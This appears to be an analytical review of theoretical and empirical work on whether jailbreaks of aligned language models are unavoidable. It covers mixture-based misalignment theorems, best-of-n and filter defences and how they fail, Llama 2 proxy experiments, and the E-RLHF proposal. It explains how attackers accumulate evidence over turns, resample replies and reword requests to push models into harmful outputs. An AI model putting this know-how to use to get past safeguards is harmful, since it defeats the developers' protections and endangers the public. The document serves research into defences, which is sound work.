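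The proof treats every reply as coming from P₊, but the model draws its replies from the mixture. Wolf and colleagues do not discuss how this affects the weight of P₋. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of P₋ after a reply drawn from the mixture, averaged over all possible replies, equals its weight before. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and the reply clearly shows which component produced it. In 99 of 100 conversations the weight falls to almost zero, and in the remaining one it rises to almost 1. Replies therefore make most conversations safer and a few much worse, and a user who can restart the conversation or request another reply can keep trying until P₋ produces one. Once a reply from P₋ is in the context, it adds evidence for P₋ without any effort from the user.

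### The best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. According to Theorem 4, this prompt length still suffices for misalignment:

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4 + ln n)

Choosing among n answers adds (ln n)/β sentences to the attacker's prompt. For n = 100 and β = 6, that is 4.61/6 ≈ 0.77 sentences, and even a million answers would add only 2.3. The developer's computation grows roughly in proportion to n, while the attacker's prompt grows with the logarithm of n.

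The proof starts from w, the posterior weight of P₋ after the prompt. Each of the n answers comes from P₋ with probability w. Wolf and colleagues assume that every answer from P₊ is better than every answer from P₋, and that the scorer always ranks the better answer higher. The user then sees an answer from P₋ only if all n answers come from P₋, which has probability wⁿ. The next table compares this with the opposite extreme, a scorer that always ranks answers from P₋ higher, for which the probability is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

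| Weight w of P₋ | Answer from P₋, n = 1 | n = 100, perfect scorer | n = 100, reversed scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | almost 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | almost 1 |

With a perfect scorer, a prompt that raises w to 0.99 no longer reliably misaligns the system. The attacker has to make answers from P₊ about a hundred times rarer, which takes ln 100 more units of evidence.

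The logarithm also follows from a general limit on selection. An answer can win only if it is among the n candidates, so best-of-n can multiply its probability by at most n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. This bound is about 3.6 for n = 100, less than the average evidence in one sentence from P₋ when β = 6. The actual divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which it is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every n.

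However, the proof of Theorem 4 contains a mistake. When all n answers come from P₋, it treats the selected answer as an ordinary draw from P₋, although the scorer has picked the best of them. For example, the earlier component's sentences score −1 with probability 0.55 and +1 otherwise, so γ = −0.1. Even if a prompt raises this component's weight to 1, the best of ten answers scores −1 only when all ten do, which has probability 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025. The expected score of the selected answer is then about +0.99, whereas Theorem 4 implies that some prompt brings it close to −0.1 or lower.

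The theorem becomes correct if every answer that P₋ gives after the misaligning prompt scores at most γ, because the best of them then also scores at most γ. With this stronger condition, the proof no longer needs to assume that P₊ always beats P₋, since no answer can score above +1. The strength of the defence depends on the probability p that the model still gives a good answer after the prompt. All n answers are bad with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hundred answers, the system fails about 0.003% of the time if p is 0.1, but 99% of the time if p is 0.0001. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer therefore defends well against components that are only mostly bad, but not against those that are always bad.

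### When the scorer makes mistakes

In practice, scorers are trained models. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n against an attack that fixes the first ten tokens of the model's answer. In terms of the mixture, those tokens are evidence in the assistant's own turn, so they should affect even a model that distinguishes between speakers. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, and the much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B scored them. Best-of-n lowered the attack's success rate from 0.897 to 0.582 on one set of harmful requests and from 0.660 to 0.285 on another.

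The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the computing effort, so each further reduction took more computation than the last. For a single prompt with a fixed p and a perfect scorer, the success rate would fall exponentially with n. Differences between prompts could explain the slower decline. A prompt keeps succeeding until n reaches about 1/p, so if p ranges over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in n stops only one more group of prompts. Scorer mistakes could also slow the decline, and the published success rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

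Drawing more samples can even make a system less safe. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analysed systems that reject answers with a safety filter and then rank the rest with a reward model. Some unsafe answers pass the filter, and the reward model may score some of these higher than any safe answer. A larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include one of these high-scoring unsafe answers, which the system then returns. If such answers make up 1% of the model's output, the system returns one with a probability of at least 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. The 63% matches the figure for the reversed scorer in the table. No misaligning prompt is needed, because a small fixed share of such answers is enough once n is well above the inverse of that share.

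Wachi and colleagues also tested this on 714 adversarial prompts, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 8B and used a separate classifier to judge whether the selected answer was unsafe. The percentages below cover the cases where at least one answer passed the filter.

| Reward model | Unsafe selections, n = 1 | Unsafe selections, n = 256 | Of these, unsafe answer beat a safe one |
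| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were identical in both rows, so the difference comes from the ranking. At n = 256, at least one safe answer passed the filter in 98.4% of cases, so most failures happened even though a safe answer was available. Theorem 4 excludes this possibility by assumption. The safety labels came from a fallible classifier, so the rates are approximate, but the comparison between the reward models is more robust because both were judged by the same labels.

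Work on other tasks supports the emphasis on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that accuracy keeps improving as more answers are sampled if most of the very highest-scoring ones are correct. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that on difficult prompts, sampling more answers makes the system more likely to accept a bad one. To address this, it proposes a series of acceptance thresholds that adapt as sampling proceeds.

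Wachi and colleagues instead limit how far the selection can depart from the filtered answers as a whole. This gives a bound on unsafe selections that does not grow with n, but the method cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter lets through. With the Skywork reward model, it returned unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases at n = 256, more often than ordinary best-of-n with the same filter.

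## Testing the theory on Llama 2

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient prompt length for any α and β, but not the values of α and β in a real model. Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate these values on Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They used the 13-billion-weight version, both as a base model and as the chat model that Meta had trained further with RLHF. Newer models are trained differently and may have quite different values. Wolf and colleagues published their code, prompts and hand-labelled answers, so others can repeat the experiments.

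### A stand-in for the undesired component

The proof of Theorem 1 takes the misaligning prompt from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on badly behaved text and used it as a proxy for P₋ to generate the prompts. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small number of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

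The training text came from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. It covers more than 100 behaviours, with 500 short statements on the desired side and 500 on the undesired side for each. Wolf and colleagues trained on 450 of the 500, going through them five times. They joined the statements in groups of three so that the proxy would keep up the behaviour over longer texts. Their main experiments cover "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". Both concern the attitudes a model expresses, so the results don't show how readily it would help with a dangerous request.

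Wolf and colleagues argue that the proxy should resemble the true component if the model's original training data included text similar to these statements. They also ran a check on the older LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion weights. For each of 100 behaviours, they fine-tuned one copy on desired statements and another on undesired ones, and classified statements by which copy gave them the higher probability. Accuracy was typically above 95% and was 100% for both main behaviours, although the smaller model reached only 80% for the desire to acquire data.

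The check confirms that the two copies differ in the intended way, but not that they are components of the original model, which is a much stronger property. The mixture equation implies that P(s) is at least αP₋(s) for every text s, so no text can be more than 1/α times as likely under P₋ as under the whole model. This limits the KL divergence of P₋ from the whole model, measured at each sentence of texts drawn from P₋. For a true component, the sum over sentences can't exceed ln(1/α), however long the texts are, so the divergence per sentence must eventually approach zero. A fine-tuned copy has no such limit. Wolf and colleagues do not apply this test to their proxies, but their measurements make it possible.

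### Two models that stay apart

In the first experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated β, β′ and σ. They used the unmodified chat model as P₊, because it already behaved well, and a copy fine-tuned on undesired statements as P₋. For each prompt length, they sampled ten prompts from the proxy and had it generate 64 eight-token continuations of each. They estimated the KL divergence as the average log-ratio of the continuations' probabilities under the two models.

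For agreeableness, the divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 as the prompts got longer, which gave β = 20 and β′ = 30. The variance of the log-ratio, estimated from 30 texts, grew by at most about 50 per sentence, so σ² = 50 and σ ≈ 7.1. A divergence of 20 means that a typical eight-token continuation from the proxy is about 500 million times as likely under the proxy as under the chat model. For anti-immigration, β was about half as large.

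The theory defines β per sentence, but the experiment measured it over eight tokens. Longer continuations can only increase the divergence, so 20 is a cautious value for β if sentences are longer than eight tokens. The same shortcut is unsafe for the upper bound β′, because it can make the bound too low. The variance comes from whole texts, so the ratio σ/β = 0.35 is hard to interpret.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the condition behind Theorem 2, that P₋ remains distinguishable after any text ending in a badly behaved sentence. They gave both models a neutral passage followed by such a sentence. The divergence was lower during the neutral passage and returned to about 20 after the bad sentence, which is consistent with the condition for the passages they tried.

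Some of the measured divergence probably has little to do with being disagreeable. The proxy had learned to write strings of short statements, while Meta had trained the chat model to answer a user, so kind statements in the same form would also be rather unlikely under the chat model. Using a P₊ fine-tuned on kind statements would largely remove this difference in form. In slides for a talk, Wolf and colleagues describe both models as fine-tuned, but in their paper they state explicitly that they used the well-behaved model without further fine-tuning. If so, the value of 20 combines differences in behaviour and form in unknown proportions.

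The chat model stayed well behaved after prompts from this proxy, which made it suitable as P₊. But this is a problem for the theory, because under the theory the chat model should itself contain an undesired component that such prompts bring out. By the test above, a divergence of 20 for each of three sentences gives a total of 60, so if this proxy is a component of the chat model at all, its weight is below e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

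### Misaligning the chat model

In the second experiment the chat model took the place of the whole mixture P, and Wolf and colleagues used a different proxy for P₋. Their theory implies that a misaligning prompt s of |s| sentences satisfies

KL(P₋(· | s) ‖ P(· | s)) < ln(1 + e^(ln 1/α − β|s|))

For short prompts, the right-hand side is almost the straight line ln 1/α − β|s|. It approaches zero once the prompt is longer than (ln 1/α)/β sentences, the length at which P₋ draws level with P₊. Wolf and colleagues measured the left-hand side as before, and it fell as the prompt grew. They fitted a straight line to the first three sentences and took ln 1/α from its intercept and β from its slope. For agreeableness, (ln 1/α)/β was 3. Across both behaviours and both kinds of experiment, they report values of 18 to 30 for ln 1/α and 5 to 20 for β.

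Wolf and colleagues then tested the chat model's behaviour itself. They used the proxy to generate ten prompts of at least ten sentences each, and sampled 32 answers from the chat model after every sentence of each prompt. They classified each answer by hand as good or bad, based only on its first sentence. In this test they scored good answers 1 and bad ones 0, instead of +1 and −1, so the behaviour expectation is the share of good answers.

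After one sentence from the proxy, all the answers were still good. The share of good answers fell as the prompts grew longer, and the turning point was close to the three sentences given by the fitted line. A default aligning instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. If the model behaves as a mixture, the instruction supplied roughly as much evidence for P₊ as one sentence of the prompt supplied for P₋.

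Wolf and colleagues also observed two types of answer, one showing the undesired behaviour and one trying to avoid it. A mixture should produce this pattern, because every answer comes from one component or the other. The falling average is less informative, since it would also appear if all the model's answers became slightly nastier with each sentence. Graded scores would make the observation stronger, because sorting answers into only two classes makes intermediate cases harder to notice.

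The chat model gave way in this experiment, after resisting in the first, because the proxies had learned different formats. Wolf and colleagues put line breaks between the statements in the first experiment, and in the second they used the markers that separate the user's messages from the chat model's replies. They explain in their appendix that the chat model could still resist with line breaks, so it could serve as P₊, whereas the version with markers misaligned it.

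Statements of the same kind misaligned the model in one format but not in the other. A mixture could explain this if the evidence has to come from the assistant's own turns, because the markers make part of the prompt look like the model's earlier replies. Unusual markers may instead weaken the effect of chat training, so that the model goes back to continuing the text it is given. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary the format and the behaviour independently.

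The format also determines which values can be combined. The first experiment's β = 20 and the second's ln 1/α between 18 and 30 belong to different proxies, and the first proxy's prompts left the chat model well behaved. These values therefore can't be combined to conclude that, with ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 guarantees a misaligning prompt of one or two sentences.

### Reading α and β off the curve

The fitted length of three sentences matches the observed turning point, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted line reaches zero at the length where the chat model's answers are almost indistinguishable from the proxy's. The proxy gives bad answers, so the chat model must also give bad answers at that length, whether or not it is a mixture.

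The estimates of α and β are also doubtful, for a reason that Wolf and colleagues do not discuss. They read ln 1/α from the divergence at length zero, which they justify by assuming that P₋ and P₊ hardly ever produce the same text. But under that assumption, the mixture equation implies that a single sentence from P₋ would be enough to identify its source, so the divergence would drop to zero after one sentence instead of declining over three.

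Suppose instead that every sentence from P₋ supplies the same moderate amount of evidence, β. The divergence then starts at about β rather than ln 1/α, because the model almost always writes as P₊ at first. The divergence stays near β until P₋ is about to take over, then falls sharply. The next table compares the curves for ln 1/α = 18 and β = 6.

| Sentences in the prompt | Fitted straight line | Mixture whose components share no texts | Mixture with evidence of 6 per sentence |
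| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 18.0 |

The totals for the two mixtures equal ln 1/α, the most that a true component can reach. The total for the straight line is twice as large, and would be with any value in place of 18, because a line that falls from ln 1/α to zero over three sentences always adds up to 2 ln 1/α. The chat model could still be a mixture with the proxy as a component, but only if α were no larger than the square of the estimated value. In the example, that would lower α from one in 66 million to at most one in 4.3 quadrillion.

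The evidence would also have to decline, from 18 in the first sentence to 12 in the second and 6 in the third, so no single β would describe it. Once P₋ dominates the whole model, its divergence from that model is close to zero, even if its divergence from P₊ is still large. The measured curve therefore cannot show how the evidence continues to decline, or how strong a defence lowering α would be.

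A stricter test would be possible with the same models. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the undesired component after a prompt s is

w = αP₋(s) / P(s)

An experimenter can compute P(s) from the chat model and P₋(s) from the proxy, which leaves α as the only unknown. If the proxy is the undesired component, and if P₋ always behaves badly and P₊ always behaves well, the share of bad answers must be proportional to P₋(s)/P(s), with the same α for every prompt. Two prompts of equal length could then have very different effects, and the theory would have to predict both correctly. Wolf and colleagues report averages over prompts of equal length, which hide these differences.

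### Does RLHF make the components easier to tell apart?

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the base model of Llama 2 13B, using five prompts for the behaviour test and 16 answers after each sentence. The base model's answers were mostly bad or irrelevant, so they counted the bad ones instead of the good ones. Bad answers appeared after the first sentence, and their share rose smoothly as the prompts got longer. For both behaviours, they used the slope of the divergence curve to estimate β at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value.

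They base their conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β on this comparison. The conjecture is somewhat plausible. A base model continues all kinds of text, so a disagreeable statement is not unusual for it. A chat model writes in a much narrower range of styles, so a sentence outside that range is stronger evidence that something other than the usual assistant is writing. A user might then need only a few such sentences to overcome a very small α.

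However, the measurement only weakly supports it, because the two estimates come from differently formatted proxies. Wolf and colleagues used the markers between speakers for the chat model and line breaks for the base model, since the markers have no meaning for the base model. The factor of five therefore reflects the change of format as well as the effect of RLHF. Both estimates also rely on slopes that need not equal β even in a true mixture, as the table shows.

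The result changes when the format includes line breaks in both cases. The base model started giving bad answers after one sentence, while the chat model remained well behaved in the first experiment. The proxies and methods still differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that RLHF protected the model quite effectively against plain disagreeable text.

Even with the original formats, RLHF did not make Llama 2 easier to misalign. The chat model still gave only good answers after one sentence and switched to bad ones after about three. If β really rose fivefold and the switch also came later, ln 1/α must have risen more than fivefold. These experiments therefore don't support the preprint's warning that RLHF can make things worse, for either behaviour.

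RLHF also narrows the model's style, which is another confound. It makes strings of short statements, kind or unkind, less likely, and this alone could increase the divergence from the proxy. A second proxy, fine-tuned on kind statements in the same format, would show how much of the increase comes from behaviour rather than style. If RLHF raised the divergence from both proxies equally, it would have made the model's style more distinctive without separating good behaviour from bad.

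Wolf and colleagues suggest that their conjecture may also explain a finding by Perez and colleagues that RLHF made some undesired behaviours more common. But without a prompt, the share of P₋ is α, which RLHF lowers according to the conjecture. So the explanation can work only if the test questions themselves supplied enough evidence for P₋ that the higher β outweighed the lower α.

### From clusters to a mixture

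The experiments so far test for the effects of an assumed mixture. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues try to derive the mixture from the model's internal activations. They gave LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights the desired and undesired statements for each of 100 behaviours. For every statement, they recorded the last token's representation, which is the list of numbers the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities.

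The representations of desired and undesired statements formed separate clusters. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, distinguished them with an average accuracy of 95.2% in the smaller model and 95.6% in the larger one. Accuracy was above 99% for agreeableness and anti-immigration. Wolf and colleagues had removed the yes-or-no question that accompanies each statement in the collection, so the clusters could not have come from the form of the question.

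This is good evidence that the models represent the difference between the two kinds of statement, but much weaker evidence about how they behave. A model needs to represent whether a message is hostile in order to reply politely, so a perfectly courteous assistant could have the same clusters. A classifier could presumably also separate statements about cats from statements about dogs, but that wouldn't be a reason to infer that the model has a persistent cat component.

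Wolf and colleagues give another argument for the step to a mixture. They write the representation r as r₋ + r₊, where r₋ comes from the undesired cluster and r₊ is the rest. The model's last layer turns r into one number per token, called a logit. This layer is linear, so each token's logit is also a sum, x₋ + x₊. The token's probability is then e^(x₋ + x₊)/Z, where Z is the sum of these exponentials over all tokens.

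Since e^(x₋ + x₊) is a product of two factors, it does not immediately give a weighted sum of two distributions. Wolf and colleagues therefore expand it as a power series and assign to the undesired component all the terms that contain only x₋:

αP₋(token) = (x₋ + x₋²/2! + x₋³/3! + …)/Z = (e^(x₋) − 1)/Z

All the other terms go to P₊. The closed form on the right is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the series. It gives a token a negative probability whenever x₋ is negative, because e^(x₋) is then less than 1. P₋ is therefore a probability distribution only if x₋ is at least zero for every token. If x₋ is 4, 1 and −1 for three tokens, the third gets (e⁻¹ − 1)/Z ≈ −0.63/Z. Wolf and colleagues report that the average of x₋ over the vocabulary is above 1, but that does not rule out negative probabilities, since the average in this example is 1.33. P₊ can also be negative, for instance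 for a token with x₋ = 2 and x₊ = −3.

The argument that P₋ contributes substantially requires another assumption. For a token typical of bad behaviour, Wolf and colleagues show that αP₋ exceeds (1 − α)P₊/(2 + η) if (x₊/x₋)e^(x₋) is below η. With x₋ = 4 and η = 1, x₊ must be below about 0.07. The result therefore covers only tokens whose logit comes almost entirely from the undesired part.

One can easily fix the negative probabilities by making P₋ proportional to e^(x₋), which is always positive, and choosing α small enough that αP₋ doesn't exceed the model's own probability for any token. The remainder then gives a valid P₊. But this works for every r₋, including one chosen at random, so the argument no longer depends on the clusters.

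Even a valid split of this kind covers only one token after one particular prompt, whereas Theorem 1 requires a mixture over whole texts. Splitting every next-token distribution separately is more like choosing a component at random again before every token. For a model that works this way, the theorem does not necessarily guarantee a prompt that fits in the context window.

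## Splitting prompts into subject and wording: a second impossibility argument

Wolf and colleagues split a model's behaviour into components, whereas Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split the prompt into subject and wording. In their theory, an attacker asks for something harmful and varies only the wording until the model stops answering safely, without needing to accumulate evidence for a hidden component. Su and colleagues prove one theorem about base models and another about aligned ones, and conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable. In slides for a talk, they restrict this conclusion to "current RLHF-based safety alignment", and they propose a change to RLHF that should make jailbreaks rarer.

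### Concept and query

In this framework, a prompt consists of a concept, which is its subject, and a query, which is how the request is worded. A plain request for a cake recipe and a request for a story in which a baker explains the recipe share a concept but have different queries. The attacker may choose any query but has to keep the concept, since someone who wants dangerous instructions gains nothing from an answer about something else.

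Su and colleagues compare the model with a "world" distribution, which gives the true probabilities of the answers to each prompt. They assume the concept alone determines which answers are possible. The query can change how likely those answers are, but it can't add or remove any.

The mixture in this theory is over the prompts in the training data. A share μ of them have harmful concepts and the rest have harmless ones:

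D = μD_harmful + (1 − μ)D_harmless

The weight μ has a different role from the prior weight α in Wolf and colleagues' theory, where the user has to supply enough evidence to raise the posterior weight of P₋. Here, a request about a harmful concept already belongs to the harmful part, so the user doesn't need to raise any weight. The weight μ matters only because it affects how much harmful material the model had to learn from.

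### What a base model learns about harmful concepts

Su and colleagues' first theorem is that a well-pretrained model reproduces harmful text if its training data contain enough of it. They measure the model's error on a prompt by the total variation distance between its answers and those of the world distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of answers. If the world distribution produces a harmful answer 80% of the time and the error is 0.1, the model does so at least 70% of the time.

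The proof uses a PAC-Bayesian bound, a standard tool for limiting how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Such a bound starts with a distribution π over models, chosen before training, and compares it with the distribution ρ over the models that training might produce. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training prompts, the error averaged over ρ satisfies

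error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + g, with g ≈ √[(KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln 1/δ) / (2n)]

The gap g shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and it increases with the amount by which training has changed the distribution over models. For the harmful prompts alone, the limit is larger by a factor of 1/μ:

error on harmful prompts ≤ (error on training prompts + g) / μ

This factor allows for the worst case. The overall error is μ times the error on harmful prompts plus 1 − μ times the error on harmless ones. The proof does not rule out a model that answers every harmless prompt perfectly and makes all its mistakes on the harmful ones. If harmful concepts make up 1% of the prompts, an overall error of 0.005 could then mean an error of 0.5 on the harmful ones.

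Su and colleagues argue that g is below 1, which would make the bound informative. The KL divergence in g grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the model. For ten billion training prompts, g is about 0.007 with a million weights and 0.22 with a billion. But if harmful concepts make up 0.2% of the prompts (μ = 0.002), dividing by μ gives 3.5 and 112. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on the error for harmful prompts. Even with a million weights, μ would have to be at least 7% for the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and the model would also have to fit the training prompts perfectly.

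A perfect fit is also hard to verify. The training error compares the model's answers with the full world distribution, but a corpus usually contains only one or a few answers to each prompt. The bound also applies only on average, over prompts like those in the corpus, so it doesn't cover the unusual wordings that attackers invent.

The theorem's conclusion is nevertheless plausible, because there is no obvious reason why a base model would make all its mistakes on harmful subjects. If its errors were spread evenly, the factor 1/μ would disappear. Removing harmful text from the corpus lowers μ and weakens the guarantee that the model has learned to imitate such text, but the error may not be larger, because the guarantee is only an upper bound.

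### Two sets of answers

The second theorem is about aligned models. For a harmful concept, Su and colleagues divide the N possible answers into H harmful ones and S safe ones, so N = H + S. The model's response to a prompt is a list of N probabilities that add up to 1. If the total probability of the harmful answers is at least some threshold t, the list is in the harmful zone. Otherwise, it is in the safe zone. Alignment moves the model's response into the safe zone by concentrating probability on the safe answers.

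A low threshold is reasonable because an attacker needs only one harmful answer and can ask repeatedly. With t = 0.1, twenty attempts at the threshold have an 88% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

The attacker is "bounded" by a number ε, which limits how far a change of wording can move the model's response. Su and colleagues measure this distance between the two lists of probabilities, not between the two prompts, so changing one word may move the response further than rewriting the whole prompt. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, a move of size ε can shift at most ε/2 of the probability from safe answers to harmful ones.

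According to the theorem, the attacker succeeds with at least this probability, either with a direct request or by rewording it:

1 − κ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(N − 1))), where a ≈ [H − 1 − (N − 1)t] / √[(N − 1)t(1 − t)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so it rises from 0 to 1 as its argument increases. The factor κ depends on the result of alignment training. It is 1 if training is equally likely to produce any possible list of probabilities.

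One can derive the formula for this case by cutting a stick of length 1 at N − 1 random points and treating the lengths of the N pieces as a random list of probabilities. The first H pieces belong to the harmful answers. Their total length is below t exactly when at least H cuts fall within the first t of the stick. The number of cuts there has a binomial distribution with mean (N − 1)t, so by the normal approximation the response is safe with probability about 1 − Φ(a). Rewording also lets the attacker reach responses just inside the safe zone, which adds the term with ε.

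The next table gives the bound for 101 possible answers, with t = 0.1 and κ = 1.

| Harmful answers | Safe answers | Direct request only | Rewording with ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 84 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

A moderate increase in the number of harmful answers raises the bound from almost 0 to almost 1. Su and colleagues argue that a large corpus contains far more harmful answers to a harmful request than the number of safe answers developers could write by hand. On this view, the safe zone is so small that a model can hardly stay in it.

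### What the probability means

The probability in the theorem is over the models that alignment training might produce. A value of 0.98 means that an attacker with the assumed power could jailbreak 98% of these models on the concept in question. The probability is not the success rate of an attack on one model.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on κ. κ is the largest ratio between the density of trained models and the density of uniformly random ones in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach. Alignment is meant to place the model deep inside the safe zone, so good training makes κ large.

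In the last row of the table, rewording can bring all but about 0.13% of random responses into the harmful zone. If alignment training nevertheless ends among this 0.13% in 99% of cases, κ must be at least 0.99/0.00135 ≈ 730, and the guaranteed probability of a jailbreak is at most 1%. For larger κ, the bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. The theorem is consistent with either very poor or very good alignment, and without an estimate of κ, we can't tell from the sizes of the two sets which is more likely.

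The sizes depend on how one counts answers. If we count ten paraphrases of each harmful answer in the first row separately, but leave the safe answers alone, there are 50 harmful answers and 96 safe ones. For a direct request with κ = 1, the bound then rises from 2% to almost 100%. If we count ten paraphrases of each safe answer in the last row separately, the bound falls from 98% to practically zero. The model is the same in each case. A correct κ would compensate for the change in counting, but the argument from sizes alone does not. It is hard to say which count is right, because a model can phrase both refusals and instructions in an enormous number of ways.

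The theorem also assumes that the attacker can find wording that moves the response by ε towards the harmful zone, which is an important part of what one would want to know about jailbreaks. With t = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, such a move is always enough, so every model is jailbreakable regardless of κ and the sizes of the sets. Wolf and colleagues instead use α and β to derive how far a prompt moves the model, although their assumptions about the components are also hard to check. To apply the theorem of Su and colleagues to a real model, one would have to measure how strongly rewording changes its answers to harmful requests. Developers could then try to reduce ε by training the model to answer different wordings consistently.

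### Can wording change the possible answers?

Su and colleagues assume that only the concept determines the possible answers. Some prompts seem to contradict this, since a request for a poem about baking a cake excludes ordinary recipes, and a request in French excludes English answers. Su and colleagues handle such cases by counting the part of a query that changes the possible answers as part of the concept, so the concept in the first example includes the request for a poem.

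This makes the assumption impossible to refute, but it also makes it less clear what the attacker may change. The attacker may change only the query, so we can't tell whether the theorem covers an attack without knowing which parts of the prompt are the query. A fictional frame, for instance, might leave the concept unchanged, or might change it from instructions to a story about someone who gives instructions. The framework offers no independent test for deciding which.

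A model may also misread the concept. If a disguised request looks harmless to the model, it responds as it would to a harmless concept, even though the attacker still wants the same information. A different kind of jailbreak leaves the model's understanding intact and prevents only the refusal. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites evidence that successful jailbreaks can suppress internal signals related to refusal. The framework treats both kinds as moves from the safe zone to the harmful one, so a developer can't use it to determine which kind to defend against.

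### Do harmful answers stay possible after alignment?

Su and colleagues assume that an aligned model can still give the answers it could give before, plus a small number of new ones. This is almost always true in the strict sense, since language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. But it has little practical significance, because a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ counts as possible even though nobody will ever see it.

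The program that generates the text can make some answers impossible. It may discard all but the most likely tokens at each step, or always take the most likely one, which leaves only one answer to each prompt. This protects against rare harmful answers only while the developer controls these settings. The slides by Su and colleagues refer to other researchers who jailbroke openly available models just by changing the settings.

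Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call alignment support-preserving if every answer with a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. They then claim that a filter making at most q queries to such a model cannot reduce the rate of harmful answers below some positive minimum. This is false in general, because a filter that always refuses never returns a harmful answer. A filter that has to return one of q sampled answers does fail whenever all of them are harmful. But for a prompt with a 24% chance of a harmful answer, the probability that all the samples are harmful at q = 64 is about 10⁻⁴⁰. The harmful rate can therefore fall almost to zero as q grows, even if it has a positive minimum for each q.

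Dutt and colleagues also measured rates of harmful answers with several filters. One filter samples q answers and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score, so it is a form of best-of-n. The prompts were cybersecurity requests and unsafe prompts from a public collection.

| Model | Harmful rate, q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
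| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The rates were still falling between 16 and 64 queries for all three models, and for two other filters. In the largest model, the last step removed a quarter of the remaining harmful answers. Dutt and colleagues interpret these numbers as a plateau above zero, but the measurement doesn't show where the decline would stop.

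The labels are also a problem, because answers were classed as harmful or not by fixed rules based on signs such as step-by-step instructions, technical terms for exploits and refusal phrases. Such rules can misclassify a legitimate security explanation as an attack and miss dangerous advice in ordinary language. Dutt and colleagues also report harmful answers from newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a small qualitative test. This is at most weak evidence for a permanent minimum, since any imperfect filter would let some harmful answers through in a limited number of queries.

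### A safer reference distribution

Su and colleagues base a practical proposal on their theory. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The reference model may assign high probability to harmful answers when given a harmful prompt, and the penalty then pulls the trained model towards those answers.

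Their variant, E-RLHF, replaces the reference distribution for harmful prompts only. It puts a short prefix that calls for a safe answer in front of each harmful prompt, and uses the reference model's response to this safer prompt as the target of the penalty. The trained model still receives the original prompt. Training requires no additional model, but someone has to identify the harmful prompts in the data.

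In the earlier RLHF example, a reward that multiplied the odds of a good answer by 148 cut the rate of bad answers from 90% to about 6%. If the prefix first lowers the reference model's rate from 90% to 30%, the same reward cuts it further, to about 0.3%.

In effect, E-RLHF trains the model to respond to a harmful prompt as though a safety instruction came before it. This is a sensible aim, but it fits the theory less well than the name suggests. The E refers to expanding the set of safe answers. Under the framework's assumption, a prefix that changes only the query can't change which answers are possible, so H and S stay the same. The prefix only shifts probability between them, which affects κ in the theorem. One could argue that the prefix also changes the concept, because a responsible answer to a request is a different subject from the answer the user wanted, but then an attacker's additions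 to a prompt might change the concept too, in which case the theorem wouldn't cover them.

### Results on AdvBench and HarmBench

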